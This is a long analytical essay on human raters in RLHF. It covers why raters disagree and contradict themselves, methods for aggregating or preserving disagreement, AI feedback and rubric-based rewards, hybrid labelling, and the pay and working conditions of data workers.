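A rater with a stable preference should judge consistently when they see the same item again later, see it in different words, see the two answers in the opposite order, or rate other items that involve the same value. The table shows how these tests separate the four explanations above, and lists remedies from Ghafouri's paper and from Harvey and colleagues.

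| Why raters disagree | What the tests would show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One was careless | The rater contradicts earlier answers, even on items with an obvious answer | Retrain the rater, allow more time or drop the ratings |
| The criterion was unclear | Each rater is consistent, but they define the criterion differently when interviewed | Rewrite the instructions or rate each quality separately |
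| Neither had a settled view | Attentive raters change their scores when an item returns or its wording changes | Leave out items nobody cares about; elsewhere, ask more precise questions and allow "unsure" |
| Their values differ | Each rater is consistent and they share a definition, but they still disagree | Keep both answers |

Consistency tests cannot distinguish an unclear criterion from a difference in values, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all of them. Finding such differences in interpretation requires interviews or a statistical check of whether an item works differently in different groups. The 63% to 77% agreement in early RLHF projects could therefore reflect any mixture of the four causes.

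The cheapest test is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch a rater who always guesses, but catching one who guesses on every fifth item takes about 110 repeats under Liu's model.

Researchers rarely report whether the same annotator would give the same label twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, which found only 56 that did. One researcher they interviewed did not know whether anyone had ever checked.

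### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, chosen because people were likely to disagree about them.

In PRISM, the same person gave near-duplicate items scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In 71 of those 136 cases the two answers were not identical, so some of the differences in score may have been justified. Only 44 cases involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. In one, a participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. In another, a participant scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54.

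The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, based largely on the content. If they could not imagine a real preference about a greeting, they counted a large swing in its score as a non-attitude. It is therefore unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They examined only contradictions, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves when they see an item again.

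Non-attitudes of this kind may do little harm, because random scores for greetings are independent noise. Scores that depend on wording are more worrying, because they can produce errors that raters share.

*PluriHarms* contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared similar ones. For three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

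But raters as a group also scored the first reactor prompt about 15 points higher than the second. Random answers would have given both prompts roughly the same average. Either the wording shifted many raters' scores in the same direction, or they saw a real difference between the two requests. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, so we can't tell which from the data.

### What the consistency filter removes

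Ghafouri and colleagues' main result is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. But the paper's appendix supports smaller effects.

The researchers measured inconsistency without repeated items by using the spread of each rater's scores. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A ratio near 0 means the rater scored the whole theme alike, and a ratio of 1 means the scores varied as much as in a random set. The researchers then split the raters at the median.

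The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. The mean for all raters lies midway between the means of the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

To get majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The published figure of 18.6% appears to add the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The researchers also report no comparison with removing half the raters at random, which would probably change some labels too, because the dataset was built around contested prompts.

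A more basic problem is that a wide spread of scores can be a sign of care. Suppose two raters each give 90 to half of all prompts and 10 to the rest. Of five prompts about self-harm, three ask for methods and two ask about helping a friend. The first rater gives all five 90. The second gives 90 to the requests for methods and 10 to the other two. The first rater's ratio is 0. The second rater, who told the two kinds of prompt apart, has a ratio of 1.2, which counts as less consistent than random.

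This could explain why the inconsistent raters were more permissive (the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgement leans towards permissiveness, but raters who recognise that some requests within a dangerous theme are harmless will also give lower scores on average. Filtering them out makes the labels stricter without making them more accurate. Having raters score the same prompts again would show which explanation is right.

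The filter does not seem to single out a demographic minority, since age, race, gender, education and politics explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. By contrast, *PluriHarms* found that traits such as education and experience of toxic content help explain systematic disagreement between raters. So the traits that help explain who disagrees with whom do not explain whose scores vary most within a theme, which is a reason not to treat dissent as a sign of inconsistency. The filter may still remove raters with a minority opinion, namely those who find less harm than others do.

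The analysis also can't show whether the filter removes tired or hurried people, because its published list of predictors doesn't include time per item or hours worked. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the suggestion that raters were inattentive by noting that even those who passed attention checks were inconsistent, but someone can pass a check and still be tired a hundred prompts later. A developer with timestamps could check whether a person's contradictions cluster late in a shift or on tasks with short time limits. If they do, collecting those ratings again after a break makes more sense than removing the person.

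Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic time limits and pay that does not penalise careful thought. They also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Disagreement remains a problem even when every rater is careful and has a settled view. Suppose 100 people each score two answers, A and B, out of 10. Sixty slightly prefer A, giving it 7 and B 6. The other 40 strongly prefer B, giving it 8 and A 1.

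| Method | What it calculates | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60 votes to 40 | A wins, and the label is the same as if everyone had chosen it |
| Ordinary reward model trained on every vote | A scores 0.41 higher than B | A wins by a small margin |
| Average by intensity | A gets 4.6, B gets 6.8 | B wins |
| Distributional reward model | A: mean 4.6, standard deviation 2.9. B: mean 6.8, standard deviation 1.0 | B is better on average and less divisive; the developer still has to choose a rule |

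Training on every vote keeps some of the disagreement, but an ordinary reward model can represent it only as a smaller gap between scores, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. It would give the same gap of 0.41 to two answers that nobody feels strongly about. With that gap and the drift penalty β at 0.1, the optimal policy would produce A about 58 times as often as B.

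Averaging by intensity takes into account how strongly the 40 people dislike A, but it relies on everyone scoring honestly and using the scale in the same way. If the 60 learned how the method worked, they could give A 10 and B 0, and A would win by 6.4 to 3.2. If the 40 then exaggerated too, the averages would be 6 and 4, the same split as in a majority vote.

A distributional reward model estimates the range of scores that people would give each answer. This matters most when a developer looking at the range would choose a different answer than one looking at the average. If the 60 had given A 10 and B 5, A's average would be slightly higher, at 6.4 to 6.2, but 40 people would still give it a 1. A cautious developer could choose B because nobody gives it less than 5.

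### Learning the range from votes

Most preference datasets contain choices between answers rather than scores out of 10, so a distributional model has to infer the range of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is. They imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on customers' votes makes the chatbot slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the grant.

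An ordinary reward model provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. With two answers, Borda count is the same as majority vote, but with more it can rank an answer above one that most raters prefer.

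Suppose the dataset also contains answers C and D. The 60 rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the 40 rank them B, C, D, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B loses to A but wins every comparison with C and D, so it wins 80% overall and gets the higher score. B's higher score reflects some of the minority's strong dislike of A, but only because C and D happened to be in the data.

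Comparisons like these also help a distributional model, because votes are split when A is compared with any other answer but unanimous when B is compared with C or D. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An answer that complies with a harmful request does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its estimated range is wide. Ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate made the reward model much less likely to favour responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Because the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, the test is weaker evidence that the method can represent people with different values.

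Votes alone do not fully determine the range. In the model that Fang and colleagues study, each answer's scores follow a bell curve, and doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. They add two yes-or-no labels per answer, which together rate it "poor", "normal" or "good", and prove that these are enough to recover the mean and the spread. The method beat the alternatives on four datasets, but those datasets lacked such labels, so the researchers generated them with other reward models or AI judges.

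Bell curves also fit the 60/40 example badly. In this model, the answer that wins more than half the votes always has the higher mean. In the example, A wins 60% of the votes but has a lower mean than B, so the model cannot fit both the votes and the scores.

### Juries and pluralistic models

Jury learning requires a developer to state whose views should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each labeller in a dataset would judge a new item. The developer then sets the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for women. The system draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted scores within each one and reports the median of the averages.

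If the 40 people in the example belong to a group that the answer insults, a developer could give them eight of the twelve jury seats, and B would win. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity decisions. But the jurors' votes are predictions, which may be inaccurate for someone who has labelled few similar items.

A model can also respond to disagreement without choosing one view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three aims. In Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of views that people hold. In steerable pluralism, it adapts to a perspective that the user specifies. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a population would.

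The aims lead to different average scores in the 60/40 example. A model that always gave B would earn 6.8, and one that knew and followed each user's preference would earn 7.4. A model that gave A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, regardless of who was asking, would earn about 5.5. Matching a population's answers makes sense for a model that simulates a survey, but it serves people badly when each of them wants one good answer. Adapting to the user works best when the answer affects only that user.

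Newer methods pursue these aims by giving the model examples of a group's past choices, training on each group's feedback separately, or combining several specialised models. Wu and Bodhwani identified 70 relevant works up to October 2026, but only 29 stated both an aim and a real group of people to test it against. They also show how a model can match the overall result while being wrong about each group. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option, a model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall 50%.

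*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even training that takes diversity into account can collapse several acceptable answers into one target. Combining specialised models brings a similar risk, because weighting them equally counts a view twice if two of the models reflect it.

### Disagreement as error in current practice

These methods remain exceptions. Fang and colleagues describe turning split votes into one majority label as the standard approach. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers on annotation, published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that practitioners often treat annotators as "noisy sensors" whose disagreements need correcting. Many AI teams resist more diverse pools of annotators because they fear that subjective labels will make results harder to reproduce. The review is a thematic reading, so it is better evidence of how practitioners treat disagreement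 than of how often they treat it that way.

Munir and colleagues go too far in some of their criticism. They say that high agreement scores require removing the annotators or labels that diverge, but clearer instructions can raise agreement too. They also argue that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Majority vote favours whichever view is most common in the pool, and demographic traits explain little of how individuals rate, so a rater can be outvoted without belonging to any demographic minority.

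Harvey and colleagues describe how pursuing agreement between raters can make data worse. One researcher was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team struggled to agree on single sentences, so they coded longer passages, and agreement improved. But a stereotype that a lawyer repeated three times now counted only once, although repetition may well influence a jury. Some managers respond to low agreement by rejecting the work and refusing to pay for it. If the instructions were ambiguous, this punishes raters for the manager's mistake, and agreement may rise next time only because raters guess the majority answer.

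### When a model needs one answer

There is also a good case for consensus. A chatbot asked how to override a reactor's safety controls must either help or refuse, even if raters disagree about which it should do. Three of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought some of their items were truly ambiguous but needed a single label anyway. Wu and Bodhwani also accept that combining judgements is useful when a system has to act.

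Even when a model must make a single decision about a request, its training data can record how the raters split. Suppose a developer treats the share of raters who call a request harmful as the probability that it is harmful, and considers a harmful answer four times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. The model should then refuse whenever that share is above 20%. The developer can't apply this rule using majority labels, because they record only whether the share is above 50%.

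The case for consensus is strongest on matters of fact. If 60 raters think a dose is safe and 40 think it is dangerous, a pharmacist should settle the question, and a model that repeated each view in proportion would endanger patients. Consistency tests don't catch factual errors like these, because a person with a firm false belief gives the same wrong answer every time. Discussion can help when raters lack information. Munir and colleagues cite research on hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement reached 71% and local experts needed to discuss the context to resolve it.

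Recording disagreement is expensive because it takes several ratings per item. A budget of 10,000 ratings covers 10,000 items with one rater each, or 2,000 items with five. Even five raters give a poor estimate of how opinion is split. If 60% of people prefer A, most of a random group of five will prefer B about 32% of the time. A developer could instead collect one or two ratings for most items and 50 or more for those where raters disagree and the answer depends on values.

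## What human work remains when models do the rating

A language model can produce fifty verdicts on an item for a tiny fraction of what fifty human ratings cost, and developers already let models do part of the rating. Much of the research on raters therefore matters less for some tasks, mainly in mathematics and programming, where people are leaving the process and their pay and hours can't matter much for alignment. In many other tasks, people now write the standard that a model applies to thousands of answers, so their mistakes can affect more answers than a mistake in a single rating.

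### How AI feedback works

AI feedback replaces the rater and leaves the rest of RLHF largely unchanged. A developer writes down its principles and gives them to a judging model with a prompt and two answers. The model picks the better answer, and its choice becomes a preference label. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave their judging model a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.

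The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to follow a list of written principles, the "constitution", and learned from the rewritten answers. A model then labelled harmlessness by using the principles to compare pairs of answers, while people still labelled helpfulness.

Newer methods often use a scoring guide, or rubric, for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI. A model wrote a guide of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, a judging model checked them against the guide, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average. In one version, an answer's score was

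r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies item j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Essential items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and ones about avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

Suppose a guide for a question about chest pain has one item of each kind, and the essential item is advice to call an ambulance. An answer that gives this advice and avoids the pitfall, but omits the other two items, scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that does everything except advise calling an ambulance also scores 0.66. Someone has to notice this and change the weights. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judging model read the whole guide and gave a single score, but that makes it harder to see how much each item counted.

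### Rewards checked by program

A program can score some answers without a judge. It compares the final number in a solution with the known answer, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It uses the scoring formula above with just one item.

When a program checks the answers, no rater can misjudge them because of a short deadline. People may still write the problems, solutions and tests, and a wrong solution in the answer key rewards wrong answers every time the problem comes up. The program also checks only the result. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring guides, researchers have used these guides to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would accept. The survey also cites an experiment in which combining program-checked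 rewards with scoring guides worked better than either alone.

No program can establish whether most professional work, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement, is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for judging it, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese feature about these workers.

### Whether AI labels are as good as human ones

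Xu and colleagues trained models on four sets of labels for the same data. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Source of the labels | Anthropic's conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a hard 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
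| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels were almost as useful as people's for summaries, but for Anthropic's conversations, training on GPT-4o's labels alone produced a model no better than the starting one. The hybrid's lead over human labels is less certain. If the comparisons were independent, distinguishing a 2.4-point gap from chance at the 5% level would take about 3,300 test prompts per model.

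The judge in these results, GPT-4o, is far behind current models, which would probably make fewer labelling mistakes.

Models can also write the scoring guides. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained one model with guides written by people, and it scored 34.8% on a medical test. Another model, trained with guides written by a model that was given a reference answer to each question, scored 35.9%. The researchers considered these scores comparable. When the guides were written by a model without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. Scale AI sells human data, so it had no commercial reason to favor the finding that human-written guides offer no advantage.

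Medical expertise may still be necessary despite this result, because the reference answers contained some of it. Physicians also wrote the criteria for the test. The researchers used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in training and in their main tests, so some of the improvement from scoring guides may reflect how that model tends to score answers.

### Sending the hard cases to people

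The hybrid in the table, RLTHF, uses a reward model to find labels that GPT-4o may have got wrong. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. For each comparison, the researchers calculate how much higher the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o chose than the one it rejected. A large gap suggests an easy case. A gap near or below zero suggests a hard case or a mistake.
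3. They reverse the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone, and send the cases just above them to people.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on GPT-4o's most reliable-looking ones. In several tests, each human label appears four times so that the AI labels don't drown it out.

Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label all of it. On Anthropic's conversations, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the human labels 74.7% of the time, and the final reward model's labels agreed 89.6% of the time. In a separate test, five rounds without any human labels raised agreement only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

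The 89.6% agreement rate in Xu's experiment is surprisingly high. In Sharma and colleagues' study, a large preference model predicted raters' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data only a little over 70% of the time. Xu's human labels were therefore probably cleaner than ordinary ones, and a hybrid that relies on ordinary raters might gain less.

The method can also miss systematic errors. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns this preference and treats the affected labels as easy, so people rarely see them. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of easy cases, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 comparisons in a dataset of 100,000. If people agreed with 90% of the labels in such a sample, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so a 3-point bias could easily go unnoticed.

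### Whether each rater's mistakes weigh more

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons and each rater labels 1,000. If people do all the labelling, the project needs 100 raters, and each supplies 1% of the labels. If people label only 6%, it needs six raters, and each supplies about 17% of the human labels. The reward model then trains on those labels repeatedly and applies what it learned from them to similar cases.

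Using fewer raters makes the bias in the human labels vary more, but doesn't increase it on average. If 6% of available raters always choose the longer answer, the expected share of labels from such raters is 6% whether the group has six people or 100. But a group of six has a 31% chance of including at least one of these raters, and each one included would supply a sixth of the human labels. With 100 raters, the share would usually be close to 6%. A mistake in the instructions, by contrast, affects every rater regardless of the group's size.

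Xu and colleagues found that repeating human labels eight times gave worse results than repeating them four times, and they warn that too much repetition can make a reward model overfit to its few human labels. They did not test how much damage careless raters would do.

A developer can offset the greater weight of each label by spending more on it. With only 6,000 comparisons to label, it could have five people label each one and still buy 70% fewer labels than before. It could also give raters more time, which they will probably need because only hard cases remain. If the developer keeps the old rate per task, raters will earn less per hour or have to work less carefully.

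Other kinds of human work affect even more of the training.

| What a person supplies | What a mistake affects |
|---|---|
| A preference label | One comparison, and similar cases through the reward model |
| A solution or test for a program | Every answer to that problem |
| A scoring guide for one prompt | Every answer to that prompt |
| A written principle | Every comparison in which the judging model uses it |
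| A check on the judging model | The developer's decision whether to trust its labels |

To check an AI judge, a developer needs human labels for the same comparisons. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI judge prefers an answer and the probability that people do. If a single model judges everything, all its labels share the same bias, so collecting more of them won't reduce it. When people are evenly split between two answers, about 1,070 independent human labels would be enough to estimate the share who prefer one of them to within 3 percentage points. That is a small job, but raters who secretly use a chatbot would ruin the check, because the developer would then be comparing one model with another.

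### Who does this work now

The vendors that supply people for this work are growing quickly. Bianet reports that Mercor's annualised gross revenue rose in four months from $760 million to about $2 billion by June 2026. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), Mercor's chief executive says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use "large armies of people". He has an interest in saying so, but the leaked document about OpenAI's projects, which involve more than ten thousand contractors, also suggests that human work continues on a large scale. Revenue doesn't show what share of the training data people supply, because AI labels may be growing faster.

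Much of the work involves writing tasks or correcting and grading answers, rather than choosing between two answers. Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, tests models with situations from her own practice and corrects advice that is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Gold reports that Mercor's experts consult colleagues in their field to create a scoring guide, then grade answers with it. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, is on a team of 40 that writes tasks based on fictional cases. Other teams review the model's answers and add information, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*.

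People still do ordinary rating. One writer in the Chinese feature, identified by the pseudonym Katya, wrote prompts, ideal answers and criteria for Mercor. On her next project, she assessed real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions.

Experts are better suited to some of these jobs than to others. When raters supply evidence on difficult questions, Coyne would let developers exclude people without relevant expertise. A panel of cardiologists can improve a model's advice about heart disease, but it is a poor substitute for the public in judging whether an answer is offensive.

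### Whether expertise changes more than the rate

Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, 24 times its top rate for work in Tagalog. Kozak earns as much in 20 hours for Mercor as in 40 hours at her school district. But credentials don't guarantee high pay. The doctoral student in Brighton whom taz interviewed started on Outlier at a few cents above the minimum wage.

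Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has spent six years interviewing platform workers, mostly in Venezuela, argues that expertise raises the advertised rate but leaves the platform in control. In his Rest of World essay, summarised by Infobae, he points out that Outlier's clause on closing accounts without notice matches word for word the clause in the 2021 terms for Remotasks, where people labelled images of cars and streets. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) describes this as the spread of gig-style terms to doctors and lawyers.

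Experts' accounts support much of this. Katya had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her which company's model she was training. Mercor suspended her project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Bianet describes a specialist at Yandex whose team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project was over. In a Josh Dzieza article quoted on the link blog *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026), workers who learn at 7 p.m. that new tasks are coming ask how long the tasks will last, to know whether they can sleep.

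A group of Mercor's workers sued the company in a Texas federal court on May 8, 2026. Their suit, White v. Mercor, alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers as independent contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026). Infobae reports that the workers include lawyers, doctors and engineers. The suit claims that Mercor sets their rates, controls their hours, watches their screens through a program called Insightful and deducted hours before paying them, which, if true, means the company has a good deal of control over them.

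The court may never decide that question. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Infobae reports that the company wants individual arbitration, in which each worker brings a separate claim to a private arbitrator. The judge ruled on the request on November 12, but the court had not published the ruling by November 16. Individual claims are more practical for highly paid workers. At Outlier's top rates, ten unpaid hours would cost an American doctor $1,800, but a Tagalog speaker would lose only $75, which is hardly worth a separate claim.

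Expertise can also make it easier to leave. Kozak has a full-time job, so she could refuse a bad project without losing her main income. That makes her freer to question a client's criteria than Katya, who had lost her previous work to AI and accepted the second project at 45 minutes' notice. But much of this freedom comes from the other job, which also takes time and energy. Kozak logs on after a full day's work, and El Cronista describes a hospital doctor who works about ten hours a week for Mercor on top of a 50-to-60-hour working week. Raters with high hourly rates may still be tired, though neither case shows that tiredness affects the ratings.

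Better terms can also be temporary. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, describes how Remotasks offered workers in Venezuela training and a minimum hourly wage between March 2020 and April 2021. The platform called this an experiment and then ended it. Outlier's current terms would give a cardiologist little protection if the company decided it no longer needed to pay $180 an hour.

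## Where better working conditions and better ratings go together, and where they conflict

A company that improves raters' jobs only to get better ratings can drop an improvement that no longer helps the ratings. The table compares seven measures by their effect on raters and on ratings. "Measured" means a study tested the effect, "reported" means workers or task designers describe it, and "inferred" means it follows from related evidence or reasoning.

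| Measure | Effect on the rater | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Paid time to think | Slow, careful work costs less income (inferred) | Fewer skipped checks on long answers (inferred); little gain in classifying pictures (measured) |
| Limits on disturbing material | Lower risk of psychological injury (inferred) | May prevent a shared lean, but may also cost experience or detail (inferred) |
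| A channel for questioning instructions | Less rejected or unpaid work (inferred) | Fewer misread instructions, but less independence if researchers settle the ratings (inferred) |
| Dismissal for low agreement | Lost income, and pressure to guess the expected answer (reported) | Leaving out the raters who agreed least did not help one reward model (measured) |
| Keystroke monitoring | Less privacy (reported) | Can reveal AI use in writing tasks (measured); shows little about careful reading (inferred) |
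| Collecting demographic data | Risk that someone identifies the rater (inferred) | Reveals gaps between groups (measured) and lets developers correct for them (inferred) |
| Moving toxic labelling to models | Less exposure overall, but less paid work (inferred) | All labels share one model's bias (inferred) |

Paying raters for more time benefits both them and developers when extra checking improves the labels. But some unpaid time has no direct effect on the labels. Díaz and colleagues cite a report that crowdworkers spend 18 minutes on unpaid work, including looking for tasks, for every hour of paid work. At that rate, a job advertised at $10 an hour pays about $7.70 for each hour worked. Paying for the search would raise raters' income without giving them more time to read each answer.

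Higher pay may not make raters think harder either. Díaz and colleagues illustrate their documentation framework, CrowdWorkSheets, with a fictional project whose designers assume that good pay makes people think harder about difficult examples. In Mason and Watts's picture-sorting experiment, higher pay did not improve accuracy.

### Protecting raters from disturbing material

Limiting each rater's exposure to disturbing material means spreading it over more people, who each get less practice. Blurring images or showing them in greyscale, two of the protections that Qian and colleagues list, can hide details the rater has to judge.

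Warnings are cheaper, but the task designers in Qian's study disagreed about how they affect the data, and the study did not test this. One designer received more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers adequately. Others feared that a warning would put workers in a certain frame of mind or drive away the people whose reactions they needed.

The second fear is reasonable. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters are sensitive to abuse, and that 80% of them call a borderline answer harmful, compared with 40% of the other 70. Overall, 52% call it harmful. If a warning leads half of the sensitive raters to leave, the share falls to 47%, and the majority vote changes from harmful to harmless. Collecting more ratings from the people who stayed would not correct this.

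Withholding the warning is a poor solution, because shocked raters may also leave or stop reading. A developer could instead ask a few neutral screening questions before the warning, record how many people decline after it, and give more weight to raters who stay and resemble those who declined. It could also pay people who leave halfway. One designer told workers that they could quit at any time without harm to their standing, but they lost their pay if they did, which gave distressed workers a reason to click through to the end.

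Using a model to label toxic text reduces raters' total exposure but can concentrate the rest on fewer people. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 texts are disturbing and each rater labels 1,000 texts. If people label everything, 100 raters see about 50 disturbing texts each. If a model labels the easy cases and sends people the hardest 6,000, half of them disturbing, six raters see about 500 each. Total exposure falls by 40%, but each remaining rater sees ten times as many disturbing texts. Those six need more protection than the original 100 did, and the other 94 need other work.

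### Questions, complaints and dismissal

Letting raters ask questions helps most when they are meant to extend the designers' judgement, because they can find out what the designers want. When raters are meant to supply independent evidence, the researchers should clarify the rating question without suggesting the answer.

The feedback channel also has to reach workers who quit a task early. One designer in Qian's study noticed that the platform offered its feedback form only at the end of a task, so these workers never saw it. Another repurposed a survey tool to show the form to anyone who tried to leave. A third had stopped collecting feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their difficulties when a form invited complaints. That designer may have been right about some complaints, but without the form they couldn't tell which ones were about a broken instruction.

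Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers reported having had work rejected or gone unpaid, often because of unclear instructions. Dismissing raters for low agreement can also punish them for unclear instructions, and it defeats the purpose of the task when their job is to report their own views.

Keystroke monitoring is the hardest check on preference labels to justify, because it records raters' activity rather than how carefully they judge. Repeating some comparisons reveals more about their care and is much less intrusive.

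### The business case for treating raters well

A manager may feel little responsibility for raters who work for a vendor's subcontractor, but still want good data. Arguing that good treatment improves the model makes the case to people who control budgets in terms they already use. One of Qian's interviewees defended warnings and support services as an upfront investment that brings better data and more engaged workers. Another said that requesters known on Mechanical Turk for paying fairly and accepting most work got their tasks done quickly. A third worked at a company where nobody would face consequences for failing to warn workers, but believed that the lack of a warning would make the data worse. In a company like that, an appeal to data quality may achieve more than the official policy.

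The objection to this business case is that it makes workers' claims depend on a benefit to the product. Someone who labels descriptions of abuse all day and stays accurate has as strong a claim to advance warning and counselling as someone whose labels get worse. If bad working conditions produced good labels, the business case would give a developer no reason to improve those conditions.

Developers could easily get good ratings from people who work in poor conditions. In Liu's model of bonus contracts, raters with poor alternatives take at least as much care for less money, so a developer interested only in labels would prefer to hire them. The Chinese trainers whom Zhang and Yang studied harmed their own health to reach accuracy that satisfied their clients. Some designers in Qian's study gave data quality as a reason to protect workers less. One designer could have used Prolific's filter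 to limit a task to people who had agreed to see sensitive material, but turned it off to get rawer reactions.

Alignment researchers reply instead that money and effort should go wherever they improve the supervision signal most. Suppose a label costs $2 and raters flip 20% of labels at random. If more time per task cuts this to 15%, each label carries 0.49/0.36, or about 1.36, times as much information. Paying for the extra time is then better than buying more hurried labels as long as each slower label costs less than $2.72.

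If haste leads raters to make the same errors, additional hurried labels won't help, however cheap they are, so the developer should pay raters to take more time. If the work is too hard for any available rater, extra time won't help much, and the money is better spent on scalable oversight. The reply is therefore persuasive as a way to choose between research projects or between optional improvements to a rating task.

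The business case for better working conditions is a much less persuasive basis for deciding what raters are owed. A lab pays its electricity bill without weighing it against the value of alignment research, and wages for completed work are no different. Labs also owe raters a warning about serious risks before they accept a task. Developers can treat both as fixed requirements and use the business case to decide on extras, such as a longer time limit for difficult answers or a second round of training.

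### What disclosure would let outsiders test

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer's choices about raters affected its data. CrowdWorkSheets lists 25 questions for developers to answer when they publish a dataset. The table summarizes all of them and shows what the answers would make possible.

| Stage | Questions for the developer | What outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the task (5) | What is subjective? What do you assume about annotators? How did you choose and test the wording? What risks did annotators face, and did they know beforehand? What were the exact instructions? | Whether different wording changes the ratings |
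| Choosing annotators (6) | Whose perspectives did you favour? Whose did you screen out? Did you select by demographics? Who was in the pool? Could its makeup have affected the labels? Did it include the communities a model would affect? | Whether the pool fits the purpose of the ratings |
| Choosing a platform (5) | Which one? Why? Did it meet your requirements for the pool? How could annotators contact you, and did this change the work? How much did you pay, and by what standard? | Whether similar projects with different pay get different labels |
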